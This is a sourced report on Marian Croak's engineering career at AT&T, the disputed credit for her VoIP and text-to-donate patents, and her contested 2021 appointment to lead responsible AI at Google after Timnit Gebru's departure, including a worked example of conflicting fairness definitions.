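# Marian Croak: her career and her public statements as head of responsible AI at Google

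## Who is Marian Croak, and what did she do before 2021?

Marian Croak (born 1955) is an American engineer who spent three decades at Bell Laboratories and AT&T, where she worked on carrying phone calls over the internet. She holds more than 200 patents. She moved to Google in 2014 and has led its work on responsible AI since February 2021. She took that job less than three months after the disputed departure of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google.

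"Responsible AI" is Google's name for research and engineering meant to make AI systems fair, safe and beneficial to the people they affect. A typical project would be testing whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. Croak's organisation is part of Google Research. Friedman and Burr (2021), in *Googler Marian Croak is now in the Inventors Hall of Fame* on Google's blog, write that its purpose is to ensure that Google develops AI responsibly and that the technology has a positive impact. That description is loose and doesn't include a way to measure success.

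### From social psychology to telephone networks

Croak grew up in New York City, studied at Princeton and finished a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 1982. AT&T's biography, *Marian R. Croak*, gives the subject of her doctorate as social psychology and quantitative analysis. She told the US patent office, in *Positively connected*, that much of her graduate research dealt with altruism and what makes people more willing to help someone in need.

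A Bell Labs recruiter noticed her at a university career fair that same year, according to USC Viterbi's *Sending Your Voice Over the Internet*. She started in the Human Factors research division, which studied how people use technology and how it might benefit them, and later moved to network engineering. In one story from her early years there, she told a tense meeting that the company's divisions were not communicating. She expected the vice president in the room to reprimand her, but received thanks instead.

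As a vice president at AT&T Labs, Croak managed more than 500 engineers and computer scientists. In 2012 AT&T made her senior vice president for applications and services infrastructure, with a staff of over 2,000.

### How a phone call becomes packets

The old telephone network opened a circuit between two phones and reserved it for the whole call, even during silences. Voice over IP (VoIP) needs no reserved circuit. It converts the voice into digital form, assembles the data into packets and sends them over the internet alongside other traffic, as federal judge Hilton (2007) explained in *Verizon Services Corporation v. Vonage Holdings Corporation*.

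In an ordinary uncompressed call, the phone measures the sound signal 8,000 times a second and stores each measurement as an 8-bit number, which makes 64,000 bits a second (64 kbit/s). It collects 20 milliseconds of speech at a time, which is 160 measurements, or 160 bytes.

To those 160 bytes the phone adds 40 bytes of headers, the labels that get a packet to the right place:

- The Internet Protocol (IP) header, 20 bytes, carries the addresses of sender and receiver.
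- The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) header, 8 bytes, tells the receiving machine which program should get the packet.
- The Real-time Transport Protocol (RTP) header, 12 bytes, holds a sequence number and a timestamp, so that the receiver can put the speech back in order.

Each packet is 200 bytes long and the phone sends 50 a second, which comes to 200 × 8 × 50 = 80,000 bits a second, or 80 kbit/s, in each direction. The headers add a quarter to the data rate. Packets holding 40 milliseconds of speech would reduce the total to 72 kbit/s, but the phone would take twice as long to fill each one, and each lost packet would contain twice as much speech.

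Delay and loss make it difficult to carry speech in packets. An email program can request a missing packet again without anyone noticing, but in a conversation the replacement would arrive too late to play. Packets sent exactly 20 milliseconds apart also arrive unevenly, a variation that engineers call jitter, so the receiving phone holds speech back briefly before playing it. If it waits 60 milliseconds, a packet that arrives 70 milliseconds late is useless, even though the network delivered it. A longer wait lets the phone use more packets, but it also makes the two speakers talk over each other.

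Bali and colleagues (2005) argued that long-run averages for delay, loss and jitter may mean little to users, because the speech coding and the methods for covering gaps determine what a listener hears. They proposed counting the disturbances that users notice.

### Internet protocol or Asynchronous Transfer Mode

Croak's descriptions of her VoIP work are nearly all about reliability. She told the USPTO that she put much of her effort into making internet voice traffic reliable, with a strong quality of service. She told Friedman and Burr that existing internet voice technologies were proprietary and did not scale, and that her team wanted something open that could support billions of calls a day.

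The rival was Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a networking method that suited telephone companies. ATM sets up a fixed path before any data flows, cuts all traffic into small cells of 53 bytes, and can guarantee a connection a certain capacity and delay, which plain internet protocol does not. In the early 1990s AT&T was planning a multibillion-dollar switch to ATM, which was attractive because it resembled the existing phone network, according to *Who is Marian Croak and would we have VoIP without her?*, a blog post by the technology vendor Heliocentrix.

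The case for internet protocol rested on having one network, because ATM offered better quality on a single call, at least on paper. AT&T was running a voice network alongside a growing data network, and Croak thought the internet could carry both. She also expected a competitor to make the change first if AT&T did not. The data side had more or less chosen internet protocol already. *Installed base momentum* (Cerf, 2023) quotes a message in which the network engineer Brian Carpenter recalled judging ATM only by how well the internet's protocols ran over it. He concluded that they ran "badly", and nearly all the useful applications depended on those protocols.

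The ATM part comes from vendors' blogs. In her 2014 remarks in College Board's *Pioneers in Computer Science*, Croak said only that AT&T was about to make a mistake by not moving to internet protocol, and that she and a few like-minded coworkers won the others over. The sources also disagree on dates. Those remarks suggest about 1994, the USC Viterbi article puts the first experiments before the web browser, and Croak told Friedman and Burr that she began in the late 1990s, after Netscape's browser had appeared. Cobb Technologies, another vendor, says ATM was the favoured option when she started at Bell Labs, but that is too early, since standards bodies settled on ATM only in the late 1980s. The mid-1990s seems the best guess for the argument inside AT&T, with prototyping continuing after that.

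Colleagues dismissed the internet as a "toy". Croak has conceded that the sceptics were right at the time, because the system did not work and was not reliable. She later used the episode as an analogy for settling conflict over AI. AT&T's senior leaders eventually adopted the technology for the core network. Haley (2002) reported in *AT&T Issues IP Challenge* that by October 2002 the company's chief technology officer, Hossein Eslambolchi, was telling a trade show that IP would "eat everything, like a Pac Man" before the decade was out.

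### Two patents

Eslambolchi was also Croak's co-inventor on the two patents that writers cite most. They filed the first, *Method and apparatus for monitoring end-to-end performance in a network*, in December 2004, and the patent office granted it in October 2009 as US 7,599,359. According to the patent, operators' monitoring tools covered the core of the network but not the access lines that join customers to it, so an operator could see a healthy network while a customer heard a bad call. Error codes were little help, because "Resource unavailable" might mean a fault in the customer's equipment, the access line, the customer's gateway or the voicemail system.

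The remedy is to record each call at every piece of network equipment that handles it. Customers' devices first register with a "border element", the gateway at the edge of the operator's network. Each piece of equipment that handles a call then records the two numbers, the time, the duration, the setup delay, the packets lost and a final code for whether the call succeeded, was blocked or was cut off. A central server gathers the records, joins those from the same call, and separates the core's data from the access lines' data. It then sorts the faults by type and displays them on a map of the network. If a call breaks up while the core's records show no faults and one border element shows heavy packet loss, a technician knows which customer's line to check.

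All four of the patent's claims concern this monitoring. The patent describes the VoIP network as background, an existing system that needs monitoring. Croak and Eslambolchi (2015) extended this approach in *Method and apparatus for providing end-to-end call completion status*. Their method follows a call from start to finish and registers a defect based on whether the call completed, instead of reacting to separate events at each machine.

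The second patent, US 7,715,368, is the one that the USPTO and many others call the text-to-donate patent. Croak has explained where the idea came from. Viewers voting by phone for contestants on the television show *American Idol* kept overloading AT&T's network, and moving votes to text messages relieved it. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, she thought that people could send donations the same way. (Text voting had other parents as well. AT&T Wireless hired a company named Mobliss to run the 2003 votes on its platform, according to MediaPost's *AT&T Brings SMS To The Party*.)

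AT&T's patent *Method and apparatus for dynamically debiting a donation amount*, which Croak and Eslambolchi filed on 28 October 2005, describes an interface attached to a phone or internet bill, such as a web page for paying online, where the customer can add a gift to charity. It never mentions text messages. A customer with a $100 bill who chooses 10 per cent gives $10, once or at regular intervals. The company debits the money from an account that the customer names, which may be the phone account itself, and passes it on. The description allows for gifts of any size, but every claim is limited to a donation set as a percentage of the bill, so the claims' wording does not cover a flat $10 gift by text message.

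The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Marian Croak* credits the text-to-donate system that she and her team created with raising $130,000 after Katrina and $43 million after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. Text donations for Haiti did exceed $30 million within ten days, 14 per cent of everything raised, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking How to Calculate Mobile-Giving's Benefits* (2010). But the American Red Cross ran its Haiti appeal with a mobile donation company, mGive, as MediaPost reported at the time, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review credited the breakthrough to organisations led by the entrepreneur James Eberhard. Eberhard had seen text giving at the London Live 8 concert, which raised more than $3 million that way in July 2005, weeks before Katrina. The patent office granted Croak's patent in May 2010, four months after the earthquake. She seems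 to have been early to the idea in the United States, but the patent is not enough to credit her invention with the $43 million.

### Did she invent VoIP?

The dates contradict three accounts of Croak's role in VoIP. Cobb Technologies calls her its inventor. Graden's *Marian Croak*, a profile for the trade association USTelecom, calls her the woman credited with its development, and Lemelson-MIT's *Marian Croak* says she established its fundamentals.

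In 1973 ARPA, the US defence research agency, suggested using packet networks for live speech, according to *A Brief Prehistory of VoIP* (2021) by Casner, who took part in the work. In August 1974, when Croak was nineteen, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the University of Southern California spoke to each other in real time over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Gray's *The 1974 origins of VoIP* (2005) argues that the Internet Protocol emerged largely from this effort. A specification for a Network Voice Protocol, listed in the references of Columbia University's *Historical Notes*, followed by 1976. The engineers' association IEEE later put up a plaque at Lincoln Laboratory stating that the work "laid the foundation" for VoIP, according to MIT News' *Real-time speech communication on packet networks named an IEEE Milestone*.

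Commercial internet telephony had other starting points. VocalTec announced its product in 1995, though TMCnet objects that this date is two decades too late as a starting point. When Verizon sued Vonage, Hilton said that seven Verizon patents covered technologies essential to a commercial VoIP service.

Croak can claim credit for the harder and duller work of making internet calls dependable enough for a national telephone company. Her patents fit that description, as does her remark that earlier technologies existed but did not scale. It is more difficult to establish how much of AT&T's conversion was her doing, because the accounts of who persuaded whom come mostly from her.

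The National Inventors Hall of Fame is more careful than the tributes and does not call Croak the inventor of VoIP. It credits her with having "worked on advancing" VoIP technologies and with furthering audio and video conferencing until it became practical. Its fact sheet, *Marian Croak* (2021), may still have added to the confusion, because it prints "VoIP (Voice over Internet Protocol) Technology" directly above the number of the monitoring patent. The Hall announced her selection in September 2021 and inducted her in May 2022. WTOP's *Hall of Fame inventor 'thrilled' to play role in pandemic-era video, audio* (2022) confirms the induction date. Michigan Public (2021) reported that she and the ophthalmologist Patricia Bath were the first Black women the Hall had chosen.

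### Google, 2014 to 2021

Croak's first job at Google was extending internet access in poorer countries. Her teams laid fibre in Africa and installed public Wi-Fi in Indian railway stations. She told USC Viterbi that the railway project was probably India's first very big Wi-Fi deployment. She also worked on Project Loon, Google's attempt to provide internet access from balloons, and explored opportunities in countries such as Cuba. She told Friedman and Burr that the job combined technology with policy and government affairs, and required understanding the communities involved. She then spent a few years adapting Google's products for new internet users.

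She then moved to site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running and recovers them when they fail. Her area covered advertising, YouTube and Google's internal corporate systems, according to *Black History Month Tech Spotlight*. Croak told the USPTO that the job, on services with billions of users, resembled her earlier work. At the same time, she led a leadership group representing more than 4,000 Black employees and worked on racial equity inside and outside the company. None of the Google jobs she has listed from before 2021 was in AI research.

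## What did she say when she took over responsible AI at Google?

Croak's move from site reliability engineering to responsible AI followed a dispute at Google over a research paper.

### The paper and Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. Bender had not, but within about a month the two of them had written a paper with Mitchell and others and submitted it to a conference on fairness and technology, according to a CNN story on KVIA's site, *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*.

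*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* contains no new experiments. Its main criticisms of large language models, as listed by Kahn (2020) in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, are that they absorb prejudice about race and gender from the text they learn from, are hard to audit because of their size, and take a lot of electricity to train and run. Another is that effort spent on ever larger models leaves less for systems that might understand language. Google had a commercial interest in the subject, since by late 2020 it was using such models for nearly all English search queries.

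Gebru mentioned the paper to Croak, who sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that rules on Google's hardest AI cases. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, which he was to read to Gebru but not send her. Gebru wrote a six-page reply. On 1 December she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If not, she said, she would leave once she had time to prepare her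 team. She also emailed an internal list for women in AI research, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because there was "zero accountability". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text of that email.

Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed, citing Gebru's email to the list as behaviour unfit for a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Gebru calls this "resignating", meaning that Google accepted a resignation she had not offered. The emails support part of each version. Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her terms, but MIT Technology Review (2020) reported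 that she expected to negotiate a date after her holiday, and Google chose the date for her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper had arrived for internal review a day before its deadline, when the rule was two weeks, and that it ignored newer research on saving energy and reducing bias. Gebru disputed the rule. Her team found that most of 140 recent papers had gone through the review in a day or less. Missing citations also seem a weak reason to withdraw a paper, because authors can add them in revision. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

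### Croak as go-between

A few days after Gebru left, Croak moderated a meeting at which researchers and the Black Googlers Network faced Dean and Kacholia, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). She was a plausible choice because she came from outside AI research and already led a group representing Black employees.

On 16 December the Ethical AI team sent a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that the team wanted Google to remove Kacholia from its chain of management, and wrote that it had "lost trust in her as a leader". The team asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru, and Google to offer her a more senior post. It also wanted an explanation of Gebru's departure, a public commitment to research integrity and a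 guarantee that Google would not punish her supporters, according to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends demands*.

Croak met the team several times in mid-December and went through the demands point by point. Alex Hanna, the researcher who had sent the letter, told CNN that the meetings felt like progress.

By 19 February 2021, Google had moved the team out of Kacholia's management but had not rehired Gebru. NDTV reported that Dean had told staff he was sorry for not handling her exit with more sensitivity, but did not apologise to her directly. Axios reported in *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) that the company had finished its inquiry into her departure and declined to say what it found.

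### The reorganisation

Google announced on 18 February that Croak would lead its Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise. She took over the Ethical AI team, researchers working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and engineers working on fairness in products. She also took over research groups for accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms, according to The Business Standard's *Google names exec to oversee responsible AI research after staff unrest*, a Reuters story.

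Google confirmed to Reuters that the centre had ten teams. Tulsee Doshi, the centre's head of product, later said it had started with "five or six", according to Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details* (2022). Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says the company consolidated "dozens" of research and technical teams. The figures may differ because a large team can contain several small ones. Ten is the safest figure for February 2021 because Google confirmed it at the time.

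Kacholia, whom the Ethical AI team did not trust, lost oversight of these researchers. So did Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally. Bengio resigned in April, Fortune (2021) reported.

Croak reported to Dean, who had said in his December email that he and Kacholia made the decision on Gebru's paper. One of the two people responsible for that decision therefore still had authority over the team. VentureBeat found that several team members learned of the new arrangement from a Bloomberg report the night before the announcement.

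### The interview

Croak set out her plans in a blog post and a six-minute video on the day of the announcement. Hejazi Moghadam, a senior programme manager in Google Research, interviewed her and published the main passages in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (2021).

She began with her doctoral research, which covered altruism and bias between groups, and said that ever since then she had kept the effects on users in mind when doing engineering. She believed "very, very strongly" that any technology should have a positive impact on society. Few people at Google would have disagreed, but a product can help most of its users and still harm a minority, which was one of the complaints in Gebru's paper. A positive impact overall doesn't settle whether that harm is acceptable.

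Croak said she was glad to support both pure and applied research. Researchers and engineers would design frameworks, software and best practices together, and research findings would inform the engineering. She added that the research "needs to be shared with the outside world as well". This was the closest she came to addressing the argument over Gebru's paper, but she did not say who would decide what to share. The same month, according to Bloomberg, a memo from Dean gave Google's lawyers a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research.

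Croak then called responsible AI a new field. She said most institutions had only developed principles in the previous five years, and that these were "very high-level, abstract principles". Google's own list, from 2018, is also abstract. It commits the company to avoiding "unjust impacts on people" but contains no test for which impacts are unjust. The research was a little older than the principles, as academics had held a workshop on fairness in machine learning since 2014. By 2016 its participants were working out definitions of fairness precise enough to write as code, as Simonite described.

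In this context, she mentioned "dissension" and conflict over definitions. She said she would like people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way, perhaps, than we're having it now", but did not say who had been undiplomatic.

Croak also said in the video that she planned a "critical assessment" of the AI systems Google was using or designing, to find gaps and reduce potential harms, according to KTVZ's *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher’s controversial departure*, another CNN story. She named self-driving cars and disease diagnosis as possible areas of work.

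Neither the post nor the video mentioned Gebru or Mitchell, whom Google had placed under investigation in January. VentureBeat pointed out that Croak also did not discuss large language models or the team's call to "rebuild trust". Confidentiality may explain why she left out the two researchers, since Google had not yet closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit and was still investigating Mitchell. She did tell employees that day that she respected Gebru and that what had happened was unfortunate. Confidentiality doesn't explain why she left out language models, which were the subject of the disputed paper and already part of Google's main product. Google did address them internally in 2021, when its Advanced Technology Review Council allowed research on them to continue "cautiously" and barred any launch without a full review under the company's AI principles.

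### Can definitions of fairness conflict?

"Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Croak asked in the interview. Simple arithmetic supports her claim that the definitions conflict. The following example and its numbers were invented for this report.

A bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified, and the bank can tell exactly who they are. One idea of fairness is to approve only the qualified applicants. The bank then makes no mistakes, but it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

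Another idea of fairness is to approve the same share of each group. If the bank approves 35 people in each, taking qualified applicants first, it rejects 15 qualified people in A and approves 15 unqualified people in B. It still makes 70 loans in total. Other equal rates distribute the mistakes differently:

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Qualified people rejected in A | Unqualified people approved in B |
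|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the qualified | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 20% of each group | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Approve 35% of each group | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Approve 50% of each group | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Approving both groups at the same rate, anywhere between 20% and 50%, leads to 30 mistakes. If a and b are the numbers of qualified people per 100 in groups A and B, and the bank approves r per 100 in both, it makes |r − a| mistakes in A and |r − b| in B. The total is at least |a − b|, which is 30 here, so the two ideas of fairness agree only when a = b.

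The example assumes that the bank knows who is qualified, but in practice people may disagree about that too. If the bank's records wrongly mark 30 people in B as bad risks, both groups actually have 50 qualified applicants, and approving all of them satisfies both definitions. Some disputes about fairness are therefore partly disputes about facts, which better data could help to resolve.

Google had already faced this problem in 2019, when a review committee in its cloud business decided against a product for judging creditworthiness because it could have unequal effects by race and gender. The committee reaffirmed the decision in mid-2020, and Google Cloud also paused custom credit projects for customers. Google dealt with the problem by not building the product, without settling on one definition of fairness for lending.

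Croak was right that the conflict is real, but a more diplomatic conversation would not change the numbers in the table. It might help people explain which mistakes they find worse, and why. Diplomacy also had little to do with Gebru's conditions for staying, which concerned who had reviewed her paper and how.

### How far the VoIP comparison carries

Croak's last argument came from her work on VoIP, or phone calls over the internet, which she said had brought together "very contentious" teams. Some people knew the internet and worked fast, while others were methodical and disciplined. There were "huge conflicts", but these settled over time, and the system went on to handle billions of calls. In its heading for this passage, Google recommends compromise, a word Croak does not use in the published quotation.

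The comparison works best for disagreements about facts. Both camps at AT&T wanted a phone network that worked, and they could check by counting failed calls and lost packets. As the calls became more reliable, the sceptics had a reason to change their minds. Dean's complaint about energy use was similar, because researchers can measure the electricity used to train a model.

A dispute over values may have no such test. The bank in the example can count all its mistakes and still not know whether rejecting a qualified person in A is worse than turning down a larger share of B. AT&T's engineers could also argue for themselves, but the loan applicants harmed by a rejection do not attend a company's design meetings.

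Croak's history also suggests that dissenters should get a chance to argue their case, though she did not draw that lesson in the interview. She had that chance as one of the dissenters at AT&T. Gebru had asked who objected to her paper so that she could answer them, but Google refused to tell her.

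## Why did Timnit Gebru and others object to her appointment?

Most of the objections came from Gebru and the people Croak was about to manage. The objections were mainly about Google and the issues it had left unresolved, though a few were about Croak herself.

### Whether she was lending Dean her reputation

Gebru's objection was partly personal. She told VentureBeat that Croak was a "highly accomplished trailblazing scientist" whom she had admired and confided in. She said it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak "legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done to her and her team.

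When someone the critics respect takes a post under Dean, outsiders may conclude that he handled Gebru's exit acceptably, or at least that the matter is closed. That could happen whatever Croak's motives, so the objection does not assume they were bad. The objection was stronger because Google had not yet finished its inquiry into the exit.

Croak's first answer was to tell employees that she respected Gebru and that what had happened was unfortunate, a word that blames nobody. She went further in May 2021 at a Wall Street Journal event, which the Journal covered in an article that an Australian site reprinted as Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. She called the exits of Gebru and Mitchell a tragedy and said she had agreed to take the post because she thought she could provide some stability in a distressing time. "I thought, maybe, I could make a difference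 and carry on the work," she said. (The article puts Mitchell's dismissal before Croak's appointment. It came the day after, so it cannot have been one of her reasons for accepting.)

This defence is reasonable, because somebody had to run the team and someone from outside the dispute might have done worse. But it doesn't answer Gebru's objection, since a new manager can steady a team and also make the old managers look better.

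The evidence on stability is mixed. In April 2021 Hanna told Bloomberg that "it still feels like we're in a holding pattern", while some other responsible AI researchers at Google were more optimistic but declined to be quoted. In *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022), Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, explained why they were leaving the team for the research institute that Gebru had founded.

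### How the team found out

Hanna called the news of the appointment "a betrayal" and said it had happened behind the team's back, The Business Standard reported. Mitchell was among those who learned of it from Bloomberg. Google still employed her but had locked her out of its systems, and she tweeted that she seemed to have been "completely erased" and her team taken. An anonymous employee told CNN that a meeting on Thursday confirmed the change and that morale in the group was "pretty low", according to KTVZ.

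Google has a partial excuse. Bloomberg's first story, which ran in South Africa as BusinessLIVE's *Google to centralise AI ethics team amid anger over researcher’s exit* (2021), cited unnamed people who expected an announcement as soon as Thursday. Google may have planned to tell the staff that day, but the news leaked first.

The leak doesn't explain why the team apparently had no say in the decision. Hanna had left the December meetings with Croak hopeful, which probably explains why the complaint was of "betrayal" and not just surprise at a news story.

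### Race, and what Gebru wrote

Press reports word Gebru's best-known objection in two ways. The technology site TNW and the Taipei Times (2021), which printed a Bloomberg story, quoted her as writing that Google was trying to "neutralize one Black woman with another". In the tweet that TNW reproduced in full, she objected to Google announcing a new organisation under a Black woman "as if we're all interchangeable" while doing nothing to acknowledge or redress the harm to Gebru's team. KTVZ described a thread of tweets that night, so the "neutralize" line probably comes from another tweet in it.

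Both versions are charges against Google, and neither addresses why Croak took the job. A commentary on another technology site, Input's *Google replaces critical Black women with a new, supportive one*, did question her motives, saying she had "already demonstrated her willingness to be a smokescreen for management", but it offered no evidence beyond the appointment itself. Her later behaviour doesn't fit that description very well. At the Journal's event in May, she called Google's figures for Black employees "pretty dismal". Black women made up 1.2 per cent of its workforce.

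Input also cited Mitchell on tokenism. She had tweeted in January that a company that keeps alienating Black women could try to undo the damage, or could look for "more Black people to like you", which she called "the tokenism approach". Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes the tweet. She wrote it about a month before Croak's appointment, so it can be read as a warning about Google but not as a judgement of Croak.

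Some evidence supports the charge against Google. It had used Croak to calm the dispute before, when she moderated the December meeting, and it had very few senior Black executives. Axios also wrote that none of her work related directly to ethical AI, which makes it easier to suspect that Google had other reasons for choosing her. Axios slightly overstated this, given her doctoral research and her seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council. She was also an experienced manager. Google could have chosen her for these qualifications and still have expected her race to quieten the criticism. Its spokeswoman declined to comment beyond pointing CNN to the blog post.

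### The surveillance patents

In May 2021, Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* reported another objection, that Croak's "past work on patents for surveillance technology has sparked criticism". The article names no critic and gives no patent number or description of the technology, so a reader cannot check the charge.

Google's *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology* describes her more than 200 patents as mostly about internet protocol technology. Her network-monitoring patent uses call records to find faults. Those records could reveal a lot about a person, but they do not include the conversation. If the critics meant this patent, "surveillance" overstates what it does. Some of her other patents may fit the word better, and the criticism would be stronger if someone named one.

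### Reporting to Dean

On 22 February, Tech Brew (2021) raised the more concrete problem that Croak would report directly to Dean, whose decisions had helped set off the dispute. On the day of the announcement, Hanna had made the related point on Twitter that there was "zero accountability" for anything that had happened in the previous three months. Gebru had used the same phrase in the email that Google cited against her.

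Croak's reporting line to Dean mattered because he had views on how ethics researchers should work. Several people told Bloomberg that he wanted the group to offer solutions when it raised issues, instead of only weighing benefits and harms. Google said Dean expected researchers to discuss existing techniques for reducing a harm, but did not expect them to invent new ones. Even this milder rule resembles his complaint that Gebru's paper ignored recent work on reducing bias. If Croak's researchers wrote a similar paper, they would be working under an executive who had already objected to one.

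Dean also had defenders. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who had known him for 30 years, told Bloomberg that Dean was "a good human being" on these issues and was distressed by what had happened. In spring 2020 Dean had helped Gebru get a promotion. But his staff's approval of him on diversity and inclusion fell 27 percentage points in a year, to 62 per cent.

The objection holds even if Lazowska is right about Dean's character, because few people can fairly judge a dispute over their own decision. A centre inside Google Research would normally answer to the head of research, but Google could still have had Croak report to Pichai on anything connected with Gebru's exit.

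### Mitchell's dismissal and the new policies

On Friday 19 February, the day after the announcement, Dean sent staff a memo with several changes of policy:

- Google would judge executives at vice-president level and above partly on diversity goals. Axios reported that this would affect their pay, while NDTV reported that it would affect their performance evaluations.
- Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, according to a CNN story republished as Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.
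- Google would more than double the number of staff working on keeping employees at the company.
- It would streamline its process for publishing research.

Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, gave a few details of the last change at a staff meeting that day. Teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help scientists through the review, and Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) is based on a recording of the meeting that Reuters obtained. The sensitive-exits policy seems to respond directly to the way Gebru left, though one employee called Dean's memo "a non-apology", according to Soga TV.

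Hours after the memo, Google fired Mitchell. It said a review had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had been under investigation for five weeks, so it began before Croak took charge of the team.

Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that Mitchell said Google had locked her out after she used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending emails between herself and Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. Google's explanation and Mitchell's may therefore describe the same act. Many firms prohibit copying company email to a private account,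 even when the aim is to document mistreatment.

We can't tell whether the dismissal was also retaliation without knowing how Google treats other employees who do the same thing, and that is not public. When Google suspended Mitchell's access in January, her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, said it was "concerned" that the company was retaliating for her activism and her support of Gebru. VentureBeat reported that shortly before the investigation began, Mitchell emailed Google, calling Gebru's firing "a really, really, really terrible decision".

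Hanna had said on Thursday that the reorganisation did not address the team's demands. By Friday night the position was as follows:

| What the team asked for in December | Position on 19 February |
|---|---|
| Remove Kacholia from the team's management | Google did so in the reorganisation |
| Apologies to Gebru from Dean and Kacholia | Dean told staff he was sorry, but did not apologise to Gebru directly |
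| A more senior post for Gebru | Google had not rehired her |
| An explanation of her departure | Google finished its inquiry and withheld the findings |
| A public commitment to research integrity | Executives told staff that they would change the review process before July |
| No punishment for her supporters | Google fired Mitchell, citing security violations |

Google had fully met one demand out of six. The removal of Kacholia was a real concession, but Hanna's complaint was largely right.

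### The call for diplomacy

Croak asked for a "more diplomatic" conversation less than three months after Kacholia had cited Gebru's email as a reason to bring Gebru's departure forward. Her request could therefore sound like agreement with Kacholia, whether or not Croak meant it that way.

Gebru had complained about this kind of response well before Croak's interview. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Google's leaders had "tone-policed" her, meaning that they criticised how she spoke instead of answering her point. In another interview that December, with VentureBeat, she objected to a companywide memo that presented "de-escalation strategies" as part of the solution. She called it "dehumanizing" and said it portrayed her as an angry Black woman.

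Mitchell had a similar history at Google. She told Bloomberg that a human resources representative had called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional after colleagues complained about her personality. Google said it found no evidence that anyone in the department had used those words. Soon after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google was asking researchers to strike a positive tone on topics it considered sensitive.

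Croak's remark can be read more charitably. In the longer version that VentureBeat printed, she talks about attempts to "standardize a normative definition" of AI principles and about conflict in the field as a whole. But she was speaking on the day she took over a team that was in dispute with its own management over who could dismiss a researcher and who could stop a paper. The two sides could discuss those questions politely and still disagree.

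In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to study whether Waymo's systems detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, and how they handled people with wheelchairs or canes. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's staff asked why skin colour interested them and what they planned to do with the results, and the meetings dragged on for months, according to Bloomberg. Waymo said it wanted to be sure any conclusions were "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

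A more polite approach might have shortened those meetings. The study continued after Gebru left, but as of April 2021 Waymo had yet to review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them.

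## What has she said since, and what came of it?

Croak made her first large public promise as head of responsible AI on 11 May 2021, at the Wall Street Journal event where she called the exits of Gebru and Mitchell a tragedy. She said Google would double her team to 200 researchers, Kanebridge News reported. She added that Pichai had agreed to a bigger operating budget for the staff who check code and products for harm and discrimination. According to Tech Brew, Croak gave no deadline or budget figure, and one member of the ethics team said she had not heard of the plan before.

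### The business case

Croak defended the plan on commercial grounds, saying that responsible development was "fundamental to the good of the business" and that "it severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way".

Ghaffary (2021), writing for Recode, reported that Luke Stark, an academic at Western University in Ontario, had turned down a $60,000 Google grant to protest Gebru's exit. FAccT, the conference that had accepted her paper, suspended Google's sponsorship. Dean called the affair a "reputational hit".

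But a company worried about its brand has a reason both to fix a faulty product and to stop a paper that describes the fault. The argument is weakest when the people harmed never find out, like a loan applicant who doesn't know why the bank said no.

### The heart monitor

As an example of her team's work, Croak described an algorithm that detects abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip held to an Android phone. She said the ethics team helped establish during development that readings from darker-skinned people varied more and contained more errors. Google had to deal with this before releasing the product.

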